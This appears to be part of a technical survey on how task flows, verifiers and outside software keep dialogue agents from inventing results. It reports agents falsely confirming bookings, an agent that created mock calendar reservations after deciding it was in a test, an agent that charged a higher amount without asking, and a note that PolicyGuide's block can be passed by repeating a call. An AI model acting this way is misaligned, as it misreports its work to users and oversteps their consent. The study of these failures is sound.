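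*Agent WARPP* (2025) separates tools that gather information, such as one that fetches a customer's profile, from tools that carry out the task, such as one that changes an address. A train agent could have its search tool from the start and receive the booking tool only when P_book is true.

A task flow could have partly prevented invention by one of Baek and colleagues' agents. When the booking site would not open, the agent reasoned that it was in a test environment and decided to "create mock reservation details" and add the flights to the user's calendar. If the calendar tool had become available only after a successful booking, the agent could not have created the entries. It could still have told the user that the flights were booked, since it needed no tool to write that. The train agent made no tool calls, so removing its booking tool would have changed nothing.

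**Checking conditions** catches a step after the model has proposed it. Ordinary code or another language model can do the check. *WISE-Flow* (2026) gives a language model the list of actions the agent has executed and asks it to decide, from that list alone, whether the next action's prerequisites are met. This keeps the agent's own claims out of the decision, although the checking model can also make mistakes.

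A condition can be met without serving its purpose. In another case from *Beyond Task Completion*, an agent told the user that a price was $131 when the tool had returned $161. The user agreed to pay a difference of $69, and the agent then charged $209 without asking again. This would have satisfied a condition that required only the user's agreement. P_book must require agreement to the specific train and fare, so that software can compare the amount the user accepted with the amount in the call.

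Tool results are not always clear either. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a travel task in which the first booking call returns "submitted", with a message that the operator has the request but has not confirmed the result. In one version of the task the ticket exists and booking again creates a second one, while in the other there is no ticket and an agent that moves on leaves the traveler without one. The message is identical in both, so the agent has to check the list of bookings to tell them apart. If a flow treated every booking call without an error message as a success, an agent that followed it perfectly would still falsely confirm the booking in the second version.

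**Filling reply templates from verified data** is the only one of the five that acts directly on the wording the user sees. A template is a sentence with gaps. Rastogi and colleagues used templates to generate draft conversations. For example, the action OFFER(restaurant=$x) becomes "$x is a nice restaurant", with the name taken from the service's data. The train agent's confirmation could be "You're booked on the [train]. Your reference is [reference]." If the state contained no reference, the software could not fill the gap and would not send the sentence.

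A template's fixed words can still be false. Air Canada's false refund rule, for example, may have come from a script that an employee wrote. Many systems also let a model add text around the template, and the model can invent details there. If it follows a correct confirmation with "There's a café on board", no slot in the train flow would contradict it.

### From dialogue managers to language models

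Older systems needed most of these controls to work. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the frame-based design of GUS remained the dominant industrial approach for more than 30 years. Its slots had types, so the slot for a departure date accepted only a date, and people wrote the questions and replies by hand. Phone assistants such as Siri brought the design to the general public around 2010.

Larger systems divided the work among three components. The first updated the dialogue state from the user's message, the second, a dialogue manager, chose the next action, and the third put that action into words. A developer could inspect what passed between them, but an error in one could spread to the next, and each needed its own training data.

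*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) supplied much of this data. It contains 10,438 written conversations between pairs of people, one playing a tourist and the other a clerk, about trains, hotels, restaurants and four other subjects. Its slots for trains include the departure station, destination, day, number of people, train ID and reference number, so they nearly match the schema above. The clerks entered the tourist's requirements into a web form, which kept them from turn to turn and used them to search a database. Later models therefore learned to imitate replies written by people who were following a structured record.

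A system trained on MultiWOZ could handle only MultiWOZ's subjects and slots. Rastogi and colleagues addressed this with the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which has more than 16,000 training conversations and covers 45 services in all. Each service has a schema that describes its slots and actions in ordinary language. The model receives this schema as input, so it can work with services that were not in its training data.

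A year later, Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, replaced the three components with one language model, SimpleTOD. It worked in a fixed sequence:

1. The model read the conversation and wrote out the dialogue state.
2. Software used that state to search the database and told the model how many rows matched, but not what they contained.
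3. The model wrote a list of actions.
4. The model wrote a reply with placeholders where names and numbers belonged.
5. Software could then fill the placeholders from the state and the database.

SimpleTOD often misunderstood the user. Its dialogue state was completely correct only about 56% of the time on MultiWOZ, partly because of mistakes in the dataset's labels. If the state contained the wrong day, for example, the system would find a real train on that day. But the model had little opportunity to make up a booking reference, because it was supposed to write a placeholder instead.

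General-purpose language models then made the training unnecessary. *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* (2023) gave such models a description of the task and sometimes a few examples. The models tracked the dialogue state less accurately than specialized models did. The experiment kept separate steps for writing the state and the reply but dropped the step for choosing an action.

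An agent that writes the whole reply in one go, as the train agent did, can also skip the other steps. It does not have to write down a dialogue state, so there may be no record to compare with the evidence. If it does not name its next action, software cannot check that action's preconditions before the agent replies. It also generates times, prices and references the same way it generates the words around them. However, it can handle requests that no developer planned for, which hand-built systems handled badly.

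Tool calls retain some of the old control. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) compares Rastogi and colleagues' schemas with the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. A service's action corresponds to a tool, and its required slots correspond to the tool's required inputs. Schlapbach finds that both leave relationships between tools largely undeclared. A booking tool can therefore require a train ID, but there is no standard way to state that the ID must come from the search tool. These schemas also cover only the calls an agent makes, and the train agent gave its false confirmation without making one.

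### Who holds the flow

Developers can restore the missing steps in several ways, which differ mainly in whether the model or outside software keeps track of the task.

| Design | Where the flow is | What happens if the model tries to skip a step |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Written instructions that the model reads | Nothing prevents it |
| Training | Habits the model has learned from examples | Nothing prevents it, though it may happen less often |
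| Model with a checker | Instructions, plus a separate check of each proposed action | The checker may catch it |
| Outside software | Code that stores the state and runs the steps | The step does not run |

*Agent WARPP* is close to the first design, since its agent has to interpret a workflow written in ordinary language. *FlowAgent* calls such systems prompt-based and those with explicitly programmed procedures rule-based. SimpleTOD's choice of actions belongs in the second row, but it left the database search and the final values to software. *WISE-Flow*'s prerequisite check belongs in the third row.

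*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a system of the fourth type. A developer writes the steps for a task such as transferring money, defines the slots for the recipient and the amount, and supplies the wording for each step. The language model only translates the user's messages into commands. A dialogue manager validates the commands, updates the state and runs the steps until it needs another answer. The flow covers only the case where everything goes smoothly, because separate routines handle corrections, interruptions and cancellations.

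This design almost completely rules out the false reference, because the model does not write the confirmation. The model can still misinterpret the user. If it turns "Friday" into a command that sets the day to Saturday, the dialogue manager will follow that command and book the wrong train.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that developers are moving toward software that sets the permitted transitions while models make the smaller decisions within them. How much invention this prevents depends on which decisions are left to the model. It is safe to let the model choose a friendly way to ask about railcards, but not to let it decide whether the booking succeeded. A developer could keep templates for the few sentences that report times, prices and completed actions, and let the model write the rest.

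## Does it help to give the model the flow, in its prompt or its training?

A developer can rely on the model itself to follow the flow. The train agent could be given its booking conditions in the prompt, answer fixed questions about them before each reply, or be trained on conversations that follow them. Researchers have mostly tested whether such agents complete more tasks or follow more instructions, and have seldom counted their hallucinations.

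### Flows as text, code or charts

In *FlowBench*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether the format of a flow matters. They prepared flows for 51 scenarios, such as searching for an apartment or asking about a bill, as ordinary text. GPT-4 then converted each into Python-style code and into a flowchart in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams. People checked that the versions matched. For comparison, some agents received descriptions of their tools but no flow.

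GPT-4 played the user. A conversation was a success if the agent achieved all of the user's goals, which another GPT-4 model judged. The tool-call score is an F1, and a call counted as correct only if the tool and all its required inputs were right. These are the results when the agent knew which scenario it was in:

| Flow in the prompt | GPT-4o: success | GPT-4o: tool calls | GPT-3.5-Turbo: success | GPT-3.5-Turbo: tool calls |
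|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 69.0 | 29.8% | 43.1 |
| Text | 41.7% | 77.2 | 37.0% | 49.1 |
| Code | 43.2% | 75.0 | 31.3% | 48.3 |
| Flowchart | 42.7% | 78.3 | 34.9% | 48.4 |

Every kind of flow helped, but for GPT-4o the differences between flows are too small to rank them by success. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo gained little from code. Xiao and colleagues recommend flowcharts, partly because people without programming experience can edit them. Flowcharts also led more clearly in a simpler test, in which the agent only had to choose the next step of a correct conversation. In that test, GPT-4o's tool-call score was 75.5 with a flowchart, 69.1 with text and 66.3 with no flow.

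These models are old, and current ones would do much better. But GPT-4o failed in more than half of the conversations even when its prompt contained the right procedure.

FlowBench measures task success and the accuracy of tool calls. Xiao and colleagues wanted to reduce "planning hallucinations", actions that conflict with knowledge about the task, but their scores don't count invented content. A wrong call might contain an invented value or just be a harmless extra search. The train agent would have had the same tool-call score if it had admitted that it couldn't make a booking instead of inventing one.

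### Set questions before each reply

In a long prompt, the instruction that matters may be thousands of words away from where the model starts its reply. Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025), in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, try to solve this by making the model restate the relevant instructions just before it needs them. They work for Emcie, which makes Parlant, an open-source framework for customer-service agents that uses this method, so they have an interest in the results.

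The model fills in a form written in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. The field names are the set questions. The model answers them in order, and each answer becomes part of the text from which it generates the next. Parlant does this in three stages:

1. **Choosing instructions.** The developer writes guidelines of the form "When X, then Y". For each one, the model copies out the condition and decides whether it applies, whether the agent has already carried out the action, and whether it should do so again. An agent taking a pizza order should offer a special deal once, for example, but a ban on recommending pineapple applies throughout. The model scores each guideline from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more activates it.
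2. **Choosing tools.** The model restates the customer's latest message and considers the tools attached to active guidelines. For each input a tool needs, it checks whether the conversation supplies a value, whether the customer ought to supply it, and whether a guess would cause problems.
3. **Writing the reply.** The model notes what it has enough information to help with and what it doesn't. It drafts a reply, then lists every fact and service in the draft with its source. If a source lies outside the prompt, the model has to revise the draft, up to a limit of five revisions.

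In the second stage, the train agent's model would have to state where the departure time and the railcard came from, and in the third, it would have to give the source of TX41. However, no outside software checks the sources it names. Parlant's prompt also lets the model repeat information from its own earlier messages and tells it to "trust that it was informed by the context at the time". This is useful if old tool results are no longer in the history, but it would also let the agent cite its own false confirmation as the source for TX41 two turns later.

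Karov and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 87 scenarios, running each one five times. Twenty-two scenarios tested only the choice of guidelines, and the other 65 tested all three stages. Each scenario ended with a customer's message, and a language model judged the agent's reply against set criteria, such as whether it offered a 10% discount. The researchers also evaluated the agent's tool calls. They compared the set questions with free-form reasoning, in which the model thinks in its own words before answering, and with no reasoning.

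| Method | Choosing guidelines | All three stages | Overall | Tokens written in the reply stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 70.4% | 85.3% | 81.5% | 54 |
| Free-form reasoning | 80.9% | 87.8% | 86.1% | 330 |
| Set questions | 84.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% | 596 |

The overall lead over free-form reasoning is about 18 runs out of 435, or fewer than four scenarios each time through the test. The comparison also favored the set questions, because all three methods had worked examples in the prompt but only the examples for the set questions included the reasoning. The others gave just the final answer. Karov and colleagues also call for tests on scenarios that played no part in developing the method, which suggests that some of the scenarios in this test did.

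The extra text adds cost and delay. The set questions took three times as many tokens as free-form reasoning when the model chose tools, but 29% fewer when it chose guidelines, a task in which most answers are short.

This test measured instruction-following. Some scenarios checked whether the agent offered invented facts or services, and Karov and colleagues say the agent passed these, among others, only with set questions. They give no separate rate for these scenarios, so the 90.2% can't be read as the share of replies without inventions.

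They suggest that repeating an instruction strengthens the model's attention to it, but they did not test this. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which measured how much attention models gave to the constraints in a prompt, gives the idea some indirect support. Free-form reasoning tended to flatten this attention, and when reasoning made a model worse at following instructions, its attention to the constraints was generally lower while it wrote its answer. It is still unknown whether set questions restore that attention.

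### Prompts for failed searches

An agent may be especially prone to inventing an answer when its search finds nothing, because the user still needs one, such as a train to book. Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026), in *When the Database Fails*, tested prompts for this situation and counted the inventions.

They took the first user message from 400 conversations in MultiWOZ and another 400 in the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset. They then simulated the database's response, which was a valid result, no results, results about the wrong subject, or an error message, with 100 conversations for each. Six small open models replied to every message under three different prompts:

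- The **plain prompt** passed on the database's response with no special instructions.
- The **honesty prompt** told the model not to hallucinate and to admit failures.
- The **recovery prompt** was a small task flow. It gave a procedure for each type of response and banned invented names, references and confirmations. After an empty search, for example, the model had to say that it had found nothing and offer to relax one of the user's requirements.

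On average, the recovery prompt cut the hallucination rate from 30.5% to 15.3% on MultiWOZ and from 20.9% to 12.2% on the other dataset. The paper defines this as the rate after failed searches, but the figures match its results by type of failure only if they also include the successful searches, after which no model invented anything. The last row below leaves those out:

| Database response | MultiWOZ: plain | MultiWOZ: recovery | Schema-Guided: plain | Schema-Guided: recovery |
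|---|---|---|---|---|
| No results | 34.3% | 26.3% | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| Wrong subject | 47.8% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 17.0% |
| Error message | 39.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| All failed searches | 40.6% | 20.4% | 27.7% | 16.3% |

The recovery prompt helped least when the search returned no results, removing fewer than a quarter of the inventions. This is unfortunate because empty results are a normal part of booking, even when all the software works.

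Much of the improvement came without a procedure. The honesty prompt alone brought the reported averages down to 20.6% and 14.0%, about two thirds of the total reduction on MultiWOZ and four fifths on the other dataset. The procedure had a larger effect on what the agent did next. On MultiWOZ, the agent took the right step, such as offering to relax a requirement, in 66.5% of replies with the plain prompt, 71.1% with the honesty prompt and 83.0% with the recovery prompt.

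One model, Phi-3, did worse with the more detailed instructions. On the Schema-Guided conversations, its hallucination rate was 32.2% with the plain prompt, 25.2% with the honesty prompt and 37.0% with the recovery prompt.

The exact rates are uncertain because software detected the inventions by searching for fixed text patterns. Nine people also read 60 of the replies to failed searches and looked for false commitments, which were bookings or specific results that the database had not returned. They found four in 21 replies with the plain prompt, two in 19 with the honesty prompt and none in 20 with the recovery prompt. These counts support the ranking of the prompts, but the overall rate of 10% is far below the automatic rates. None of the six false commitments followed an empty search, whereas the automatic rates predict about five or six such cases in a sample of that size. The software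 may have flagged vague or harmless wording that the readers accepted.

The study also stopped after one reply. In a real conversation, the user might agree to a later train, and the agent would have to search again and report the new result faithfully.

### Planning values before writing the conversation

Training could make these habits less dependent on the prompt. *FaithDial* made small chatbots more faithful by editing the human replies they learned from. Developers of tool-using agents often have another language model write the training conversations, and that model can invent values.

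Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026), in *ToolWeave*, reduce this risk by deciding where each value will come from before any dialogue exists. Their system works in five steps:

1. A language model designs a set of tools for a subject such as customer support, so that the output of one tool can serve as an input to another.
2. The system selects a sequence of tools and writes a user goal to go with it. It keeps the pair only if an LLM judge finds that they match well enough.
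3. A planner splits the sequence into smaller goals and assigns a source to each tool input, either the user or earlier information such as a tool result. It also holds back some of the user's values at random, so that the assistant has to ask for them.
4. Language models playing the user, the assistant and the tools write the conversation from the plan, while a shared memory keeps track of the values.
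5. The system rephrases some user messages and adds failures, such as a call with a missing input, followed by a recovery.

In one plan, the assistant opens a support ticket and then looks up its details. The user must supply the problem description, and the ticket number for the lookup must come from the result of the first call. This is the same rule as the "permitted source" column in the train agent's schema, but here it applies to the training data rather than the live conversation.

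Khandelwal and colleagues checked 200 conversations each from their own dataset, the existing ToolDial dataset, and a version of ToolFlow that they recreated from its published prompts. The table gives the share of conversations with each type of error, and one conversation can have several.

| Error | ToolWeave | ToolDial | ToolFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool name | 0% | 30.5% | 5.0% |
| Invented input name | 0% | 3.5% | 0% |
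| Unsupported input value | 20.0% | 4.5% | 46.5% |
| Unsupported statement by the assistant | 0% | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| No error | 80.0% | 46.5% | 16.5% |

The difference in the assistant's statements matters especially for the train booking, because the agent may have learned its false "You're booked" from conversations containing this kind of error.

ToolWeave did less well on values. It had fewer errors than ToolFlow but over four times as many as ToolDial. ToolWeave's conversations contain about twice as many tool calls as ToolDial's (3.2 on average, compared with 1.5), which creates more opportunities for error but explains only part of the gap. Khandelwal and colleagues say in their summary that planning cut invented inputs from about 53% to 20%. In their table, 53.5% is the share of ToolDial conversations with *any* error, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. They also don't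 say whether people or a language model labeled the errors.

In one of the remaining value errors, the user asked to charge $201.40 to a credit card and the assistant entered 20140. The plan had given the right source for the amount, but a plan can't ensure that the model copies it correctly.

The paper's sample conversation has a different problem. The plan for a ticket search lists three inputs, but the final call includes a fourth, an urgency of "medium", which might be a default setting. The simulated tool returned the ticket even though its priority was high, whereas a real search might have found nothing. Training on this conversation therefore gives the model an example in which an unplanned value causes no harm.

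The researchers then trained three models on each dataset and tested them on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model has to get every step of a conversation right:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 9.3% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| ToolDial | 1.8% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| ToolFlow | 7.5% | 23.5% | 10.1% |
| ToolWeave | 21.1% | 39.8% | 29.5% |

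These scores measure task success. The most relevant part of the test leaves out a detail that a tool needs, so the model should ask for it. Llama-3.1-70B's score on this part rose from 10.5% to 37.0% after training on ToolWeave. The trained model probably made up fewer details, but a model can also fail this part by asking the right question and then making the wrong tool call.

The models trained on ToolDial did worst, even though its conversations had the fewest value errors, so other features of the data must matter a great deal. For instance, ToolDial conversations never have more than two tool calls, while nearly half of ToolWeave's turns require several.

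Khandelwal and colleagues also replaced their planner with a ToolFlow-style one, leaving out the fifth step with both planners. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 13.6% to 7.5% with the replacement. Their planner is clearly useful, but it also determines how the tool calls are grouped, so the fall may have little to do with where values come from. A more direct test would be to train one model on conversations with invented values and another on the same conversations with those values corrected, then count the invented values in each model's own conversations.

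### Do rigid formats weaken reasoning?

Tool calls and Parlant's set questions both require the model to write in a fixed format. Critics object that the model may solve the problem less well because it has to attend to the format at the same time.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which gave five models the same questions with and without format requirements. When the models had to follow a set JSON structure, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on school math problems fell from 76% to 49% and Llama-3-8B's from 75% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's stayed at 89%. Strict formats sometimes helped with classification, where the model only has to choose from a list of answers.

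Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In a puzzle about the last letters of names, GPT-3.5-Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. Parlant's form avoids this by putting the questions before the reply.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. He pointed out that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for the two conditions, and that one prompt for the JSON condition mentioned neither JSON nor the required fields. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored one to four percentage points higher with structure on all three reasoning tasks. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), an independent check, accepted much of this criticism but still found that structure can hurt performance.

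Later studies separate asking for a format from enforcing it. Enforcement, or constrained decoding, means that software blocks any token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show when this is safe. If the model's reasoning stays the same, its chance of giving the correct answer *Y* becomes

P(*Y* with enforcement) = P(*Y* without enforcement) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

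where Z_t is the total probability of the tokens that the format allows at step *t* on the way to *Y*. No Z can be greater than 1, so enforcement can't make the correct answer less likely, as long as the format permits that answer. In their experiments with eleven open models, enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and output format were the same.

Results from other experiments differ on whether the losses come from asking for a format or enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for a format lowered open models' scores by 3.9 points on average, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost nothing from the request, and some improved. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON changed three models' accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy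 by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Since the results vary so much between models, a developer has to test the one they plan to use.

The difficulty of the task matters too. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026; not the Fan who led the HalluHard study) compared free-form reasoning with a long JSON form on 100 hard math problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% either way, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53% with the form. Fan attributes most of that fall to replies that hit the length limit, so the result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding of no loss for Haiku 4.5 on math. But GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as long. On competition problems, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell only from 96% to 91%.

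GPT-4o, the model in Parlant's test, fell from 56% to 44% on Fan's math problems, but on customer-service tasks it did better with Parlant's JSON form than with free-form reasoning. Those tasks mostly require the model to notice the right instruction, which a form can help with, and they involve few long calculations that the format could disrupt.

Letting the model reason first and format afterward avoids most of the loss. In a further run of Fan's test, Haiku 4.5 scored 82% this way, against 54% when it did both at once and 89% with no format. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes doing this within a single reply, enforcing the format only once the model produces a trigger token. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a tool call, the model skipped its visible reasoning and its score fell from 60% to 10%.

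These studies measured the accuracy of answers, and Lee and colleagues also measured writing quality, but none counted invented details in conversations. A format can still directly affect whether the model invents details, because it determines which values the model may write. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, warns of the "wrong answer, valid schema". A made-up departure time in a correctly formatted field is one example.

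Suppose the train agent's search returns trains at 09:02 and 09:32, and the user chooses the 09:32. Without enforcement, the model assigns a probability of 50% to 09:15, 30% to 09:32 and 20% to 09:02. If the format allows only times from the search results, the software blocks 09:15, and the probability of the correct time doubles to 60%.

If the user hasn't chosen yet, the correct entry is "not chosen". If the format doesn't include that entry, Nguyen and colleagues' condition no longer holds, and enforcing the format makes the model choose one of the two trains without support. A developer can avoid this by allowing "unknown" in every field that the user or a tool hasn't filled yet, and by letting the model ask a question instead of making a call.

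## Does it help when software outside the model tracks the task?

A model that has the flow in its prompt still has to work out from the conversation which steps are complete. Ordinary code can track this instead. It stores the slot values and finished steps, and either selects the next step or passes a suggestion to the model. If the code records a booking only when the booking tool returns one, a false "You're booked" in an earlier reply does not change the record.

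Systems that track the task in software outside the model complete more tasks in most tests, sometimes many more. Their effect on hallucination is less certain because few of the studies measured it.

### Genie Worksheets

*Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stanford system in which code makes most of the decisions. The language model mainly translates the user's messages into a formal record and puts the agent's next actions into words.

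The developer fills in forms called worksheets, which are declarative, meaning they list what a task needs rather than the paths a conversation might take. For each field (slot), a task worksheet gives a type, a description, whether the agent needs a value, whether the user must confirm it, and a condition for when the field applies. A university help desk, for example, asks for troubleshooting details only if the user has chosen troubleshooting. The worksheet also lists the actions to run once the fields are full, such as submitting a ticket.

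A knowledge worksheet describes a database or a collection of documents. A field can require a value from one of these. For example, the restaurant in a reservation must be an entry in the restaurant database. Other fields take their values only from the result of a tool call or query. Together, these two restrictions come close to the "permitted source" column in the train agent's schema.

Each turn has four steps:

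1. **Parsing.** A language model reads the user's message, the agent's last reply and the current record. It writes short Python statements that fill a field, change one or start a new task.
2. **Querying.** If the user asked a question, another component built on a language model turns it into a formal database query, and the software runs it.
3. **Deciding.** Code applies a fixed policy. It deals with the user's question first, then requests any confirmation that is due, runs actions whose fields are complete, and asks for the first required value still missing. The output is a list of "acts", such as reporting a result or asking for a value.
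4. **Replying.** A language model writes the reply from the acts, the record, the user's message and the agent's previous reply.

In the last step, the model does not see the rest of the dialogue history. If a train agent of this design somehow invented the reference TX41 in its first reply, the model would still see it in the second turn but not in the third, unless someone repeated it. The record would never contain it. However, only an instruction limits the model to the acts, so it could still add an unsupported remark about a café on board.

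Joshi and colleagues first tested Genie on StarV2, a benchmark of task-oriented conversations, where the system has to choose the agent's next act. AnyTOD, the best earlier system, combined a specially trained model with programmed policies. The scores are F1:

| System | Bank | Trip | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyTOD, best version | 65.0 | 62.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with the policy in its prompt | 55.1 | 42.7 | 82.5 |
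| Genie with GPT-4o-mini | 82.5 | 80.5 | 90.3 |
| Genie with GPT-4 Turbo | 82.5 | 83.4 | 92.7 |

The small GPT-4o-mini did better with Genie than the larger GPT-4 Turbo did without it.

They then asked 62 people to complete one of three tasks, with either Genie or a GPT-4 Turbo agent that could call the same knowledge tools. These are the shares of conversations in which the user achieved the goal:

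| Task | GPT-4 Turbo agent | Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a restaurant | 54.5% | 91.6% |
| Submit a help-desk ticket | 0% | 80.0% |
| Enroll in two courses | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| All | 21.8% | 82.8% |

The GPT-4 Turbo agent submitted forms too early in all three tasks and skipped confirmations. It also made up information in 16 of its 31 conversations. For Genie, the error analysis instead sorts parsing mistakes by cause. The study therefore shows that Genie completed far more tasks than an agent that often hallucinated, but not how much Genie reduced hallucination.

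Most of the parsing mistakes were wrong tool calls or mishandled questions, such as searching the wrong source. To expose these mistakes, Genie restates how it interpreted a question when it answers, and asks for confirmation before taking any action with outside effects.

### Restricting the next step

Other systems leave more of the conversation to the model but limit what it can do next. They differ in what they restrict.

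*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into states, each with its own prompt and tools. After each step, a language model or a simple rule, such as a search for the word "Error" in a tool's output, picks the next state. On database questions, GPT-3.5 succeeded 63.7% of the time with StateFlow and 50.7% with ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting under a single prompt.

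Rewriting the ReAct prompt to follow a better order of steps raised GPT-3.5's score to 57.7%, about half of StateFlow's gain, without any outside software. The same rewrite did not help GPT-4, which scored 60.2% with the original prompt, 57.9% with the new one and 69.3% with StateFlow. Wu and colleagues tested StateFlow on database queries, computer commands and a household game, but not on conversations with users.

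*SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turns a written procedure into a decision graph and offers the model only the function calls that belong to the next nodes. The researchers report 99.8% accuracy on their own customer-service benchmark. In a household game, though, the model sometimes ignored the procedure and picked up a desk lamp instead of the object it was supposed to examine under the lamp. Restricting the functions presumably could not prevent this, because "take" was the right function with the wrong object. A booking agent could make the same kind of mistake by calling a permitted booking tool with an invented train.

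FLAP, a 2024 system by Roy and colleagues, restricts the text the model generates. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the model receives a set of predefined plans, each an ordered list of actions. FLAP then uses constrained decoding to keep the model's own plan consistent with them.

*FlowAgent* restricts replies as well as tool calls. Before each decision, code shows the model which steps it cannot take yet. After the decision, code rejects any step whose preconditions are not met, and the model tries again. Telling the user the result of a hospital appointment counts as a step, and the agent must make the booking call first. If a user says "Just tell me the result of the appointment" before that call, the software can block the answer.

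This rule is meant to prevent errors like the train agent's false "You're booked", but it works only if the model labels its reply correctly. The category for questions outside the flow has no precondition, so a false confirmation with that label might get through.

### PolicyGuide

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) pairs a general-purpose agent with a second model, the verifier, which tracks the conversation and sends the agent instructions for its next step.

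Before any conversation, a language model lists the types of request in a company's policy, plans the steps for each and writes them as a graph. Software then checks that a path leads to every node, that every tool in the graph exists, and that each tool that changes data has a node where the verifier can authorize it. GPT 5.4 wrote one graph each for an airline, a retailer and a phone company, and each graph had between 104 and 158 nodes. Kang and colleagues compared the graphs with the policies but did not edit the graphs.

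During a conversation, the following happens after each user message and before the agent replies:

1. The verifier compares the user's requests with the stored record. It adds new requests and drops those the user has abandoned.
2. For each open request, it starts from the last recorded position in the graph and moves forward, citing evidence that each step is complete.
3. It stops at the first incomplete step and writes an instruction for the agent.
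4. Code saves the new positions and gives the agent the instruction.

In one example, a customer asks for flight HAT136 from New York to Los Angeles on November 15, and the agent immediately tries to book it. The verifier makes the agent ask for the customer's user ID first. Over the following turns, it directs the agent through the customer's profile, the flight search, the payment method, baggage and insurance, and a summary for the customer to approve. It authorizes the booking tool only after these steps.

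If the agent tries to change data without authorization, PolicyGuide's code removes the call and runs the verifier again. It does this only once per user message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call will succeed.

The verifier has strict rules about evidence:

- A fact, a customer's eligibility or a completed action counts only if a tool result confirms it.
- The user's own choices and consent count from the user's messages.
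- A statement by the agent does not count as evidence.
- If the user supplies a fact that the policy depends on, the agent has to look it up, and the tool result takes precedence.

In the train booking, the agent's false "You're booked" would not advance the request, so a later change of booking could not be based on it. But the verifier runs before the agent writes its reply, so although it can instruct the agent to search first, it can't stop the false sentence from reaching the user.

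### τ²-bench and pass^k

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on τ²-bench, a 2025 benchmark of customer-service conversations in which a language model plays the customer. The agent receives a written policy and tools for looking up and changing data. Depending on the task, it must make a change or refuse one. It succeeds if the final database is correct and the conversation meets certain written conditions. In the phone-company tasks, the customer must do some steps, such as switching off airplane mode, so the agent must give instructions in the right order and check their effect.

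Customers need an agent that works every time. Pass^k measures this as the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. If it has made *n* attempts and succeeded in *c* of them, then

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose the train agent attempts the same booking four times and succeeds three times:

| k | Groups of k attempts | Groups with only successes | Pass^k |
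|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. When the agent attempts each task four times, pass^4 is the share of tasks in which it succeeded all four times.

The next table compares a ReAct agent running on GPT 5.4 with the same agent under two forms of supervision. PolicyGuard, an earlier system, checks the conversation only when the agent proposes a change to the data.

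| Domain | Measure | Agent alone | With PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | Pass^1 | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.775 |
| | Pass^4 | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | Pass^1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.809 |
| | Pass^4 | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Phone company (114 tasks) | Pass^1 | 0.384 | 0.406 | 0.866 |
| | Pass^4 | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |

PolicyGuide tripled pass^4 for the phone company. Its lead over PolicyGuard for the airline and the differences in retail are small enough that they could be due to chance.

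Kang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the policies. In the phone company's policy, 54% of the requirements make one step depend on the outcome of another, compared with 5% for the airline and 4% for the retailer. Fixing a customer's phone may also involve no change to the company's data, in which case PolicyGuard has nothing to check. PolicyGuard would have missed the train agent's original reply for the same reason.

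These scores measure whether the agent completes the task, not whether it invents facts. An agent that makes the right booking but describes a nonexistent café on board can still pass, unless one of the written conditions covers the café. If the agent cannot make the booking, it fails even if it admits this.

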